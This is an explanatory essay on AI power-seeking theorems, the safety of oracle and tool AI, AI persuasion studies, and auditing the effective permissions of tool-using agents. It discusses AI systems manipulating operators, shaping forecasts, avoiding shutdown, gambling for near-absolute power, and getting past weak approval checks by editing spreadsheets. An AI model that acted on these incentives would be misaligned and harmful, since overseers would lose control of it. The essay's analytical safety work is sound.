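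Suppose there is no fee and the agent cares about the second region, valuing each 1 there at w. If the region's four bits all start as 1s, the agent gets 2 + 4w by leaving them alone and 4 by burning them all, so it burns them if w is below 1/2 and leaves them alone if w is above 1/2. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, since Δuᵢ is 4w.

If the second region's bits instead start as 0s, the agent burns them whenever w is below 1, because a 0 is worth nothing to it. If w is above 1, the agent burns its own four bits to turn the second region's 0s into 1s. Caring about a region therefore protects it from change only if the agent already likes the region more or less as it is.

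Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude from the Bit Universe that the agent won't leave the human region alone, whatever its values, except in the rather special case where the bits are already 1s. They also use the model to show when the agent would trade. If seizing the second region's energy takes two units and its inhabitants will sell the same energy for one, the agent does better to buy it, but it seizes the energy once doing so takes no units. They therefore expect cooperation to last only while it benefits the agent more than force would. They think it is reasonable to assume that cooperation is more beneficial only if the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

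Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds it plausible but not very informative that an agent with no concern for humans would treat them badly. He has no concern for the welfare of coffee beans, for example, and grinds them every morning. On Theorem 3, he notes that decision-makers move resources from one region to another all the time, and often should. For a catastrophe, an agent would have to come across an option that drains enough resources to permanently disempower humanity, and prefer it to leaving those resources alone. He argues that the theorems don't show that either is likely.

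Thorstad also points out that human designers would presumably set the weights. If they gave the human region a large weight, the agent would want to move resources into it. But in the example, an agent with a high w fills the second region with 1s, which is good for the inhabitants only if they want 1s too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, so the two are unlikely to match. Thorstad replies that this claim may be important but that their theorems do little to support it.

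Thorstad also suggests two simple fixes. In the first, the agent estimates the probability that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiplies the act's utility by that probability. In the original example, burning the second region would then be worth 4 times the probability, compared with 2 for staying home, so the agent would stay home if the probability were below one half. However, if burning the region were worth 400 instead of 4, the agent would stay home only if the probability were below 1 in 200. In the second fix, the agent ignores any act whose probability falls below a fixed threshold, so a larger utility can't outweigh a low probability. Both fixes depend on the agent estimating the probability honestly and accurately.

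### Ranking options by power

Tarsney objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's results rely on substantial assumptions about regions and how resources change over time. His own model uses decision trees in which some steps are random, so a strategy gives each final outcome a probability. Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent's position in the tree can then be described by the set of lotteries it can choose from.

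Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility but that we know almost nothing about what it values. He represents this ignorance with a randomly generated utility function. The random process can't favour any outcome over another or rule out any range of utility functions, and it has zero probability of making the agent indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney then compares four ways in which position A might give an agent more power than position B.

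| Relation | A gives more power than B if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | It is more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | It is almost certain to choose A |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose A as B |
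| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | It is more likely to choose A, but not certain to |

Power is therefore a convergent goal under all four relations, but only in the weakest sense under permuted inclusion. Tarsney's example shows why. One action gives a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. Another lets the agent choose between two lotteries, both of which make outcome 2 more likely than outcome 1 and keep outcome 3 at 1/6. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will take the first action, even though the second offers more choice, and an agent with the opposite preference will take the second. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference. The additional lottery doesn't make a random agent more likely to take the second action, because it appeals only to agents that would have taken that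 action anyway.

Some of these results look close to trivial. Gallow has argued that if we define power as a cost-free ability to pursue one's ends, it is obviously useful to have, but for that very reason the claim is uninteresting. Part of Tarsney's answer is that his results also tell us something about the costs and risks an agent would accept. Suppose the agent can keep a position worth v, or gamble on getting a more powerful one worth V. The gamble fails with probability p and leaves it with an outcome worth f, which is worse than either. It should gamble if

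p < (V − v)/(V − f)

Under interiority, V is higher than v for any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes, so it would always accept some risk of failure, though that risk may be tiny. If v is 0.60, V is 0.61 and f is 0, the agent should gamble only if the chance of failure is below about 1.6%.

Tarsney thinks his results lend some support to more specific claims about instrumental convergence. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed, so surviving gives it at least as many lotteries to choose from. Free information can't reduce an agent's choices either, since the agent can ignore it. He is less confident about money and computing power, because applying his results to them requires assuming that they help with any goal.

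*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly shows that if an agent gains new policies and its old ones remain available at the same value, the best value it can achieve never goes down. But acquiring real resources may take time, change the environment or provoke a response from others, and the result no longer holds if any of these makes the old policies worse. Tarsney likewise accepts that real choices rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, because taking one path usually closes off others.

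Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that, without further assumptions about the agent's goals, no single measure of power can rank every pair of positions and predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His example has four possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives the other three equal chances. Position B lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

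An agent that is easy to please might value three of the outcomes at 1 and the other at 0. It gets an expected utility of 1 from A and 5/6 from B, so it chooses A. An agent that is hard to please might value only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It gets 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B, so it chooses B. Which position a random agent is more likely to choose depends on how common each kind of agent is, and Tarsney's assumptions don't determine that. For example, we couldn't say whether an AI system would prefer a secure backup of itself or a small chance of a fortune without knowing something about what it wants.

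### Opportunities for near-absolute power

This problem mostly goes away if an agent has a chance at absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is worth more than absolute power to any agent that maximises expected utility. He admits that absolute power is probably unattainable, but nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive.

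The formula above shows how much risk an agent might take to get absolute power. If we set the value of absolute power at 1 and the value of failure at 0, the agent should gamble whenever the probability of failure, p, is below 1 − v, where v is the value of its prospects without the gamble. An agent whose prospects are worth 0.1 would accept up to a 90% chance of failure, while one that already expects to get most of what it wants, with prospects worth 0.95, would accept only up to 5%. Tarsney similarly argues that near-absolute power would tempt most such agents unless their ordinary prospects were already very good or the costs of seeking power were very high.

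He does not settle how often a random agent would make a bid that is likely to fail. As a rough estimate, if we assume that agents' ordinary prospects are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of agents that make the bid equals its chance of success. One in ten would therefore make a bid with a 10% chance of succeeding.

An agent with many rivals also has less power to gain. Tarsney describes a world much like the present one, in which even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power, and seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life. He thinks that in such a world, knowing that power is a convergent goal may help us relatively little in predicting what AI agents will do.

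In the extreme case that Carlsmith describes, an AI has both a high chance of succeeding if it tries to take over and many ways to do it. He expects the two to go together often, but one can occur without the other. For example, ten routes that all require lying are useless to an agent that refuses to lie.

These models suggest that a wider range of actions matters mainly if it increases the best gain available to the agent, after accounting for the resources used and the chance of failure. In the Bit Universe, the agent would stay home even if there were ten other regions like the second one, as long as entering each used three units of resources. If entering just one of them used only one unit, the agent would leave. More options can still matter because they make it more likely that at least one uses few resources, is safe or is acceptable to the agent.

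### Using small gains to get larger ones

One reply is that even a very small gain can matter if it gives the agent access to something larger. Suppose entering the second region takes two units of energy, so the agent gains nothing by entering. Now add a third region that contains a single bit, which the agent can burn without using any energy. This bit alone doesn't help the agent, because its best possible utility at home is still 2. But the agent can enter the second region by combining the energy from that bit with the energy from burning one of its own. It then has three 0s left to set to 1, for a utility of 3.

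Small gains can also compound. Suppose an agent can enter a series of regions, and each one requires it to spend all its energy and returns twice as much. An agent that starts with one unit of energy has 1,024 after ten regions. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success and the agent loses everything when it fails, it has about a 35% chance of getting through all ten. An agent that values every unit of energy equally would still keep going, because each attempt returns an average of 1.8 times the energy spent, but an agent that needs only four units would stop after two regions.

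This makes it risky to judge options one at a time. Taking away the tenth region would halve the maximum the agent could end up with, but taking away its first unit of energy would leave it with nothing. Someone who considered only what the agent could gain with that one unit might see no reason to take it away. But a long series of steps also gives people more chances to notice and respond. Carlsmith adds that the first superintelligent AI would probably emerge in a world that already had many somewhat weaker AI systems, which people could use to improve security and help monitor the superintelligent one.

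The agent also has to foresee what its first step will lead to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that their agent always finds the best strategy, and they acknowledge that their model doesn't predict when a more limited agent would begin to act this way. In the single-bit example, an agent that looked only one step ahead would have no reason to burn the bit.

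## Whether a question-answering system has a narrow action space

An agent confined to its home region leaves other regions alone, however much it would gain from entering them. A question-answering system seems to be a real example, since it has no browser or bank account and only produces answers for people to read. Several researchers have proposed building very capable AI in this form, arguing that it would be safer, some because it would have few actions and others because it would have no goals. Critics doubt that a system has little power just because it can only answer questions.

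### Tools, services and scientists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI" in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. *Tools versus agents*, a blog post about the critique, quotes his definitions. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays it to the user along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. If someone asked for a way to prevent human suffering, either system might come up with one plan to cure all diseases and another to kill everyone, but the tool would leave a person to choose between them.

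*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes Karnofsky's example of Google Maps, which he says is far more intelligent than he is at planning routes but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximize. A commenter in *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, an online discussion of Bostrom's work, replied that we could also describe Google Maps as having the very modest goal of arranging the pixels on a screen to show the shortest route, and as indifferent to everything else. On Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems, however, a program with only this goal would still have a reason to take extra computing power if it could, and if that led to better routes. Google Maps doesn't do this because it searches only over routes.

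In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a broader alternative to a single general agent, in which AI could provide a comprehensive set of services, each carrying out a bounded task with limited resources in a limited time. Some services would act as well as answer questions, so his proposal restricts the task more than the type of output. Drexler did not think this resolved worries about agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing, "Their importance is assumed, not debated."

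*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) separates an AI system's affordances, the actions available to it, from its goals. It argues that a system needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to be dangerous in the way people fear, and that removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Its example of having no affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't act on the world. The paper's proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals and as few affordances as possible.

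The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, averages over the theories and outputs the probability that the answer is true. As long as the question is consistent, only one probability is correct, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effects. It would also remember nothing from earlier questions.

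Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real neural network would only approximate the correct probabilities. Today's chatbots don't meet the description either. Bengio and colleagues think a model that has only learned to predict human text isn't goal-directed, but that later training on instructions and human feedback typically makes it so. A user could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carrying out each answer and feeding back the results. Companies have commercial reasons to build such systems.

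### Answers that change what they describe

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle, an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous". One of the dangers it reviewed, according to the summary in *Oracle AI*, is social engineering. A sufficiently skilled oracle might trick, bribe or blackmail its operators into giving it more control. An earlier blog post, *Dreams of Friendliness*, argued that a powerful system that doesn't share our values is very frightening "even if it only 'wants to answer questions'".

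An oracle can also affect the world without any plan to escape, because people act on its forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month if its depositors stay calm and a 99% chance if they panic. They will panic if a trusted oracle puts the chance of failure above 50%, and stay calm otherwise. The oracle could then publish either 5% or 99%, and its forecast would be correct because of how depositors responded to it.

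Suppose the oracle's training rewards accuracy, measured by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the bank fails, 0 if it survives). A correct forecast p has an average error of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. The oracle scores better by ruining the bank, because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict.

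Bengio and colleagues raise the same concern about any system that maximises its long-term accuracy, since it might improve its accuracy by making the world more predictable. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy, useless questions. An oracle with either incentive would have a use for influence over people, even if it had no interest in money.

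The bank example is also a problem for the Scientist AI, because the question has two correct answers. Bengio and colleagues propose asking for the probability assuming that the output has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. If the depositors would stay calm without a forecast, the system would then answer 5%. A second copy of the system could estimate whether publishing that answer would cause harm.

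### Counting messages and counting outcomes

The oracle in this example could ruin a bank by choosing between two numbers. The size of such a choice in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible messages. For the table's last row, we assume a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes.

| Output | Possible messages | Size in bits |
|---|---|---|
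| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of 1,000 listed options | 1,000 | About 10 |
| A reply of 1,000 tokens | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | About 16,600 |

Nearly all possible 1,000-token replies are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sensible replies. Specifying one of them would take about 3,300 bits.

Answering repeated questions also widens a system's action space. Ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 combinations, slightly more than a single choice among 1,000 options, and twenty allow about a million.

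The number of possible messages limits how many different outcomes a single answer can bring about, because the same message in the same circumstances always has the same effect (or the same chances of various effects). It doesn't limit how serious those outcomes are. A one-word answer could lead a mayor to evacuate a city. Even a 1,000-token reply changes nothing in the outside world if nobody reads it. Turner and colleagues' theorems count outcomes, so all unread replies amount to one option for a system whose goals concern only the outside world.

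If someone reads the reply, the possible outcomes depend on what that person can do. A loan officer who can only approve or reject an application has the same two options whether the system writes one word or several pages, though the longer reply may make approval more likely. A company director reading the same pages could hire people, move money or change the system's permissions.

The effect of an answer also depends on who else reads it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two players each search one of two places for treasure and split it if they both find it. If an AI system tells only one player where the treasure is, her average share rises from 1/2 to 3/4, but if both hear the advice, it stays at 1/2. Mattsson and colleagues also prove a more general result for a large class of games in which one player's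 gain is the other's loss. If public advice is always enough for a defender to work out her best strategy, an attacker can always use it to work out his, provided he can compute at least as much as she can and can solve systems of linear equations.

Much of the remaining limit disappears if a computer automatically runs whatever the system writes, because a reply of a few lines can be a program that downloads a much longer one. The outcomes then depend on what the computer can access, and the length of the reply hardly matters. The bookkeeping firm's chat assistant could write the same script as its agent, but the bookkeeper would have to decide to run the chat assistant's script.

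### How far text moves people

Persuasion experiments are the most direct evidence of how much a system can do through its readers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them to take a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, models instructed to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 percentage points, while models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible shifted it by 8.3 points.

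Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a single 200-word message by the same model, so a system that can reply to objections has more influence than one that answers once. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and skilled people persuade others, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. One group of human persuaders was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

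This study also tested a narrower channel. The AI models normally wrote almost 300 words per message and replied within a second. The researchers limited them to about 55 words, sent after about 92 seconds, to match the debaters. This eliminated the models' lead over debaters who had practised against them. But the limited models still had about 70% of their usual effect with less than a fifth of the words, so influence falls much more slowly than the number of bits.

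Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated their attitudes again, and the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The remaining effect is still detectable, but a system that needed someone's lasting support would probably have to keep talking to them.

These figures measure opinions, but a system needs people to act in order to acquire resources. In the last of the four experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with an AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 UK adults and found that AI models raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. They found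 no sign that the models and strategies that changed attitudes most were also the ones that changed behaviour most. The effects on behaviour were mostly among people who already supported the cause. We therefore can't convert a ten-point shift in opinion into an expected amount of money or access.

Signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus are also very easy. To get a server, the firm's chat assistant would need to persuade someone with the authority to provide one, who would then have to do so without reporting the request. In all these experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade people and paid the participants to take part. The results are good evidence that AI models can influence readers, but not that they would try to gain resources this way.

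A system with many readers could succeed even if each reader was very unlikely to comply with its request. If one reader in 1,000 would comply and nobody would report the request, the system would have about a 63% chance of success after 1,000 conversations. But if one reader in 100 would report it, someone would report the request before anyone complied about ten times in eleven. Suspicious readers therefore help a lot to keep the system's action space narrow, provided that somebody acts on their reports.

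### A chatbot rewarded for sales

A chatbot that talks to customers doesn't fit neatly into the POWER theorems. Turner discussed such a case with an online critic, who imagined a chatbot salesperson whose reward is the amount the customer pays. If the state is just the text written so far, the model is an evenly branching tree, like the one with the student's blog, so the theorems predict no tendency to seek POWER. The critic thought this showed a gap in the theory, because a sufficiently capable chatbot might manipulate the customer, gain control of resources and stop anyone from interfering.

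Turner replied that instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, but the critic had described only one. In the text-only model, nothing that happens in the world can affect the chatbot's ability to write more text, so there is no power for it to gain, and most goals don't favour one string of text over another.

The critic then proposed a model whose state includes the position of every atom on an Earth-like planet, with the chatbot's words appearing somewhere on it at each step. Some message might cause the customer to start a process that hacks a bank and sends the company trillions of dollars. If so, a policy that maximises payments would send that message or one at least as profitable. Turner answered that if every sequence of messages leads to a different state, this model has the same structure as the first, so goals drawn at random still favour no particular message. The critic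 thought random goals were the wrong test, and that simpler goals should count for more because people are more likely to build systems with them. Turner agreed that the goals we might actually give an AI system are highly structured, and that we should still expect instrumental convergence in practice.

Turner is right about what the theorems imply, but the critic's chatbot would still be dangerous. Like the system that recommends posts to earn clicks, it has a reason to influence the people who read its output, and control over other resources could help it do so. If the company instead based the reward on a grade that an employee gave each reply before any customer saw it, the chatbot would not have this reason to influence customers, though it might have one to influence the employee.

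Turner also pointed out that the states no longer have equal POWER if someone can switch the chatbot off. Suppose the chatbot chooses between two replies on each of ten turns, so there are 1,024 possible transcripts, 512 for each opening reply. If one opening reply makes the company switch the chatbot off, only one transcript follows that reply, and 512 still follow the other. If each transcript gets a random reward, avoiding the switch-off is best in 512 of 513 draws on average. The share would be far lower for goals that ignore wording, but a system that only writes text can still have a reason to avoid being shut down.

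### Limiting the incentive or the channel

Armstrong later developed two designs for safer oracles. The first is the *counterfactual oracle*, which has no incentive to influence its readers. Before anyone sees an answer, a random event erases it with some small probability e. If that happens, nobody reads the answer, and the system's reward depends on how well it matches what later happens. If people do read the answer, the system gets a fixed reward c. Its expected reward is

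e × (average score when nobody reads the answer) + (1 − e) × c

The answer affects only the first term, which covers the cases where nobody has read it, so the system can't improve its score by changing what people do. The oracle in the bank example would publish 5%, because that is the most accurate forecast if depositors never see a forecast.

This safety makes the oracle less useful. If e is 1%, people lose one answer in every hundred, and the system needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores to learn from. Someone also has to be able to measure the outcome afterwards without relying on the answer. The biggest drawback is that the oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer. For example, it might correctly predict a traffic jam under that condition, but if drivers see the forecast and take another road, the jam may never form. The forecast is still useful as a warning,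 but people can't use it to learn what will happen once they act on it.

Users can get more out of a counterfactual oracle by asking it to predict the report that a team of experts would write on a problem if the oracle's answer were erased. The team has to write the report only when the answer is actually erased. This could save a lot of work, but the predicted reports would be no better than those the experts could write themselves.

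The counterfactual design does not narrow the channel. An oracle could still write thousands of words, and if its training had given it some goal besides the intended reward, it could use those words to pursue that goal. Erasing one oracle's answer also doesn't help if people read a similar answer from another oracle.

The second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can instead choose only from a fairly short list of answers that people have prepared, and it earns its reward on one question at a time. It can't make an argument, offer a bribe or write a program unless someone has put one on the list. People can check in advance that they would accept the consequences of every option, including the wrong ones.

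The main drawback is that someone has to think of the right answer first. The design therefore suits problems where the candidates are easy to list but hard to choose between, such as deciding which of 1,000 chemical compounds to test next. It can't produce a new proof or an unexpected plan. People could get around this by having the oracle build a text one word at a time from a list of 1,000 words, but after 1,000 choices it would have sent almost 10,000 bits, and nobody could have checked all the possible texts in advance.

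The two designs work well together because each makes up for a weakness in the other. A low-bandwidth oracle rewarded for accuracy would still choose to ruin the bank if both forecasts were on its list, while a counterfactual oracle would have no reason to. If the counterfactual oracle had some other goal, a short list of answers would limit how far it could pursue that goal.

### Features that keep a text channel narrow

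The most important restriction is that no software automatically executes the answers. Without this restriction, the system's effective action space includes whatever the programs it writes can do, and limits on answer length offer little protection. A person who runs every suggested script without reading it provides hardly any more protection than software would.

Asking one-off questions and giving the system no memory prevents it from building up influence over many answers. It can't learn which arguments work on a particular reader or continue a plan it began last week. This protection isn't complete, because copies of a system with the same goal could each try separately to influence people in the same way, and people may carry information between sessions by pasting earlier answers into new questions.

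If a system's goals don't depend on the effects of its answers, it has no reason to choose an answer for those effects. Counterfactual rewards and the Scientist AI are both meant to produce such a system, but this feature is the hardest to confirm from outside, so the other features are still worth having when developers believe they have achieved this one.

Checkable answers limit the system's freedom to choose. If someone asks for the prime factors of a large number, only one set is correct, and anyone can check it by multiplying. The system can give the right answer or fail to, but it can't use the answer to say anything else. A request for a computer program leaves much more freedom, because many programs may pass the same tests, and some may also do other things. If the request is for a mathematical proof, a proof checker could examine it and report only whether it passed. People would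 then receive one bit, however long the proof was, but they would learn nothing about why the theorem is true.

The firm could use its chat assistant in a way that has all of these features, such as having it sort each invoice into one of 20 categories, which takes about four bits, in a new session each time, with a bookkeeper checking the result. The bookkeeper could instead consult it all day in one long conversation, take its advice on which suppliers to trust, and paste its scripts into the payment system without reading them. In both cases the assistant would only have permission to write replies, but in the second its effective action space would include much of what the bookkeeper can do.

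## How combined tools give an agent more actions than it was granted

Other programs can extend what an agent can do, much as a bookkeeper extends what a chat assistant can do by running its scripts, but programs respond automatically, so the agent doesn't have to persuade anyone. An agent's list of tools is therefore only a starting point for working out what it can bring about.

### Following an action to its effects

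We can define an agent's effective action space by starting with the actions its owner granted and adding every effect that other software or people produce in response. We then add whatever those effects lead to, and repeat until nothing new appears. The final set is the *closure* of the granted actions.

Suppose the bookkeeping firm lets an agent read and edit a spreadsheet of invoices and do nothing else. Every night, a separate program pays the invoices listed there.

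| Round | What the procedure adds |
|---|---|
| Start | Read the spreadsheet; edit the spreadsheet |
| 1 | A new invoice appears on the list |
| 2 | The nightly program pays it |
| 3 | The supplier delivers the goods |
| 4 | Nothing new |

The agent has no payment tool, but its effective action space includes paying a supplier. Whether this lets the agent acquire resources depends on what the supplier sells, since the agent might have a use for computing time but not for printer paper.

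If the firm makes the permission read-only, the agent can't add an invoice, so payment is no longer in the closure. Requiring a person's approval can also remove payment from the closure, because the agent can add an invoice but can't approve it. But this check fails if the person approves invoices by ticking a column in the same spreadsheet, since the agent can tick it too. It also fails if the person checks the list at five o'clock and the program runs at midnight, because the agent can change the list in between. And it adds nothing if the person approves whatever is on the list.

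Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, puts the procedure in mathematical form. A rule (S, T) means that once everything in the set S is available, everything in T becomes available too. If A is the set of granted actions, the calculation starts with C₀ = A and continues with

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ (every T whose S is contained in Cᵢ)

With n possible actions and effects, the calculation stops after at most n rounds. If there are m rules with at most k conditions each, the computing time grows only in proportion to n + mk, so a firm could repeat it whenever it adds a tool.

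The result is only as accurate as the rules used to compute it. Spera's model assumes that abilities never run out, so it can overstate what an agent can do. For example, if an agent has $200 and can afford to rent a server or buy an advertisement, but not both, the closure would still include both.

A missing rule is worse, because the closure then leaves out something the agent can do. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) describes a checker that traces which dangerous operations each entry point of a program can reach. In a trading application, it caught all 8 holes that Takashita had planted, while the application's old test, which searched one file for forbidden names, caught 2. But in a note-taking program with 38 entry points, the checker found only 3 of the 11 that could reach a dangerous operation, because it didn't recognise two features of that program's code.

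### Safe parts that are unsafe together

Suppose the firm has one agent that can add invoices and another that can approve them. Neither can cause a payment alone, but together they can. Spera proves that two sets of abilities can each be safe but unsafe when combined, and that this can happen only when a rule has at least two conditions.

Spera acknowledges that the proof is simple and that security researchers have known about the problem for decades. For example, *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) gave a method for checking whether someone could pass data improperly across a network of computers that each had their own security accreditation.

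Spera, who has a provisional patent on the method, also looked for joint conditions in 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks, and found them in 42.6%. This measures how often tools depend on one another, not how often the combinations are dangerous. The two agents are a counterexample to Spera's claim that extra abilities bring diminishing returns. Permission to add invoices gives the firm's agents one new ability, while permission to approve them gives two, approving and paying. A reviewer who has approved several harmless tools therefore can't assume that the next one will add as little.

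### Borrowed authority

The agent with the spreadsheet uses the nightly program's authority to spend money without gaining that authority itself. Norm Hardy described an early case of this in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, users could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

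Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's authority, not to the code that wrote the output. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to specify which one it was using for which file. A list of forbidden file names would have needed updating whenever somebody added a sensitive file. Hardy's solution was *capabilities*, tokens that both identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file couldn't have directed output there.

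Someone auditing an agent therefore has to check both the agent's own permissions and what each program that uses the agent's output is allowed to do, and on whose behalf.

An agent can also be the deputy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a chain in which one agent summarises a user's request and passes part of it to a second agent. The second agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user. The tool accepts the call as genuine, even though the call may have little to do with what the user authorised.

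### What an audit can decide

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether an auditor can always work out in advance who might end up with a permission. They represent a computer system as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is something it might have access to, and each cell lists the rights that user or program has to that thing. A fixed set of commands can change the table. For example, one command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A right *leaks* if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that didn't contain it before.

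They proved that no procedure can decide, for every such system, whether a given right can leak. They showed that a table of rights can imitate any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, so that a particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can predict, for every machine, whether it will reach that state.

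Harrison and colleagues stress that their result doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent's permissions are safe. The closure calculation always gives an answer because its list of possible actions and effects is finite and fixed. In the 1976 model, commands can keep creating new programs and files without limit. If they can't create anything, an algorithm can always determine whether the permissions are safe, although the time needed probably still grows exponentially with the size of the table. An agent that can write programs or start other agents is closer to the unlimited case. Its owner can make its permissions easier to audit by restricting what it can create.

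In one example from the 1976 paper, a program borrows another program's right to read a file and then gives the right up. This counts as a leak, but an auditor who compared the permissions before and after would see no change.

Harrison and colleagues also recommend removing trustworthy users from the table before asking whether a right can leak. Otherwise the answer is trivially yes, because the owner of a file can always share it. If an auditor leaves out the manager who could give an agent a payment tool, the auditor is assuming that the manager would refuse, however persuasive the agent is.

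The question is much easier to answer in a more restricted model. In *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) were concerned that even simple protection rules can interact in very complex ways. In the take-grant model, which they helped develop, users, programs and files are points, and arrows between them represent rights. A program with a "take" right over another point can take any right that point has, and a program with a "grant" right over another point can pass its own rights to that point. Programs can also create new points and give up rights.

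A program can gain a right only if some point in the diagram already has it and a suitable chain of take and grant arrows connects that point to the program. Bishop, in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (1988), notes that a computer can check this in time proportional to the size of the starting diagram, even if programs can create any number of new points. A firm that kept its agents' permissions in this form could therefore recheck them after every change.

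In the model, two active programs that cooperate can pass rights in either direction, whichever way the arrow between them points. This also suggests treating delegation between agents as two-way. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) treats every communication path between agents this way, because an agent that receives a task can influence the sender through what it returns.

However, an audit of rights alone would miss the payment in the spreadsheet example. The agent never gets the right to pay, because the nightly program keeps that right and acts on information the agent wrote. Bishop uses separate rules for the flow of information, since someone can learn what is in a document without having the right to open it. An auditor needs to trace how information flows as well as how rights are passed on.

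### Code runners and general computer use

A single-purpose tool adds a short list of rules to the closure calculation. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) contrasts a tool that sends cryptocurrency with one that operates a computer through mouse clicks. The second tool has too many possible effects for a short list. A code runner does too, because the agent can use it to write new tools. The main limits are the connections and passwords available to the code.

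General-purpose tools also give an agent other ways to do what a dedicated tool does. Stein points out that ChatGPT could get into a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, a browser with the user's login, or a code runner with the right access token. Removing the dedicated tool would still leave the other two.

Takashita tried to measure this by asking a commercial coding agent to list all its tools in one session and sort them by ten types of effect, such as writing a file, reaching the network or contacting a person. The agent listed 143 tools. One of them, a shell that runs typed commands, could produce five of the ten types on its own.

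For each type of effect, Takashita then worked out whether the agent could still produce it with the shell if the other tools that could produce it were removed. It could still produce five of the ten types. The other five needed credentials that the shell didn't have. Removing only the shell would have eliminated just one type, because other tools could produce the rest.

This is weak evidence about agents in general because it covers a single session, the agent classified its own tools from their descriptions, and the count doesn't account for any approvals the software required. But it illustrates why an auditor should list an agent's credentials and connections as well as its tools.

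Single-purpose tools are also easier to supervise. Zhu and Cai (2026) explain in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a call to such a tool specifies the operation and its details, so the service can check who is asking and whether the request is valid. This is harder if the agent does the same thing by clicking on a screen.

### Harm from acceptable steps

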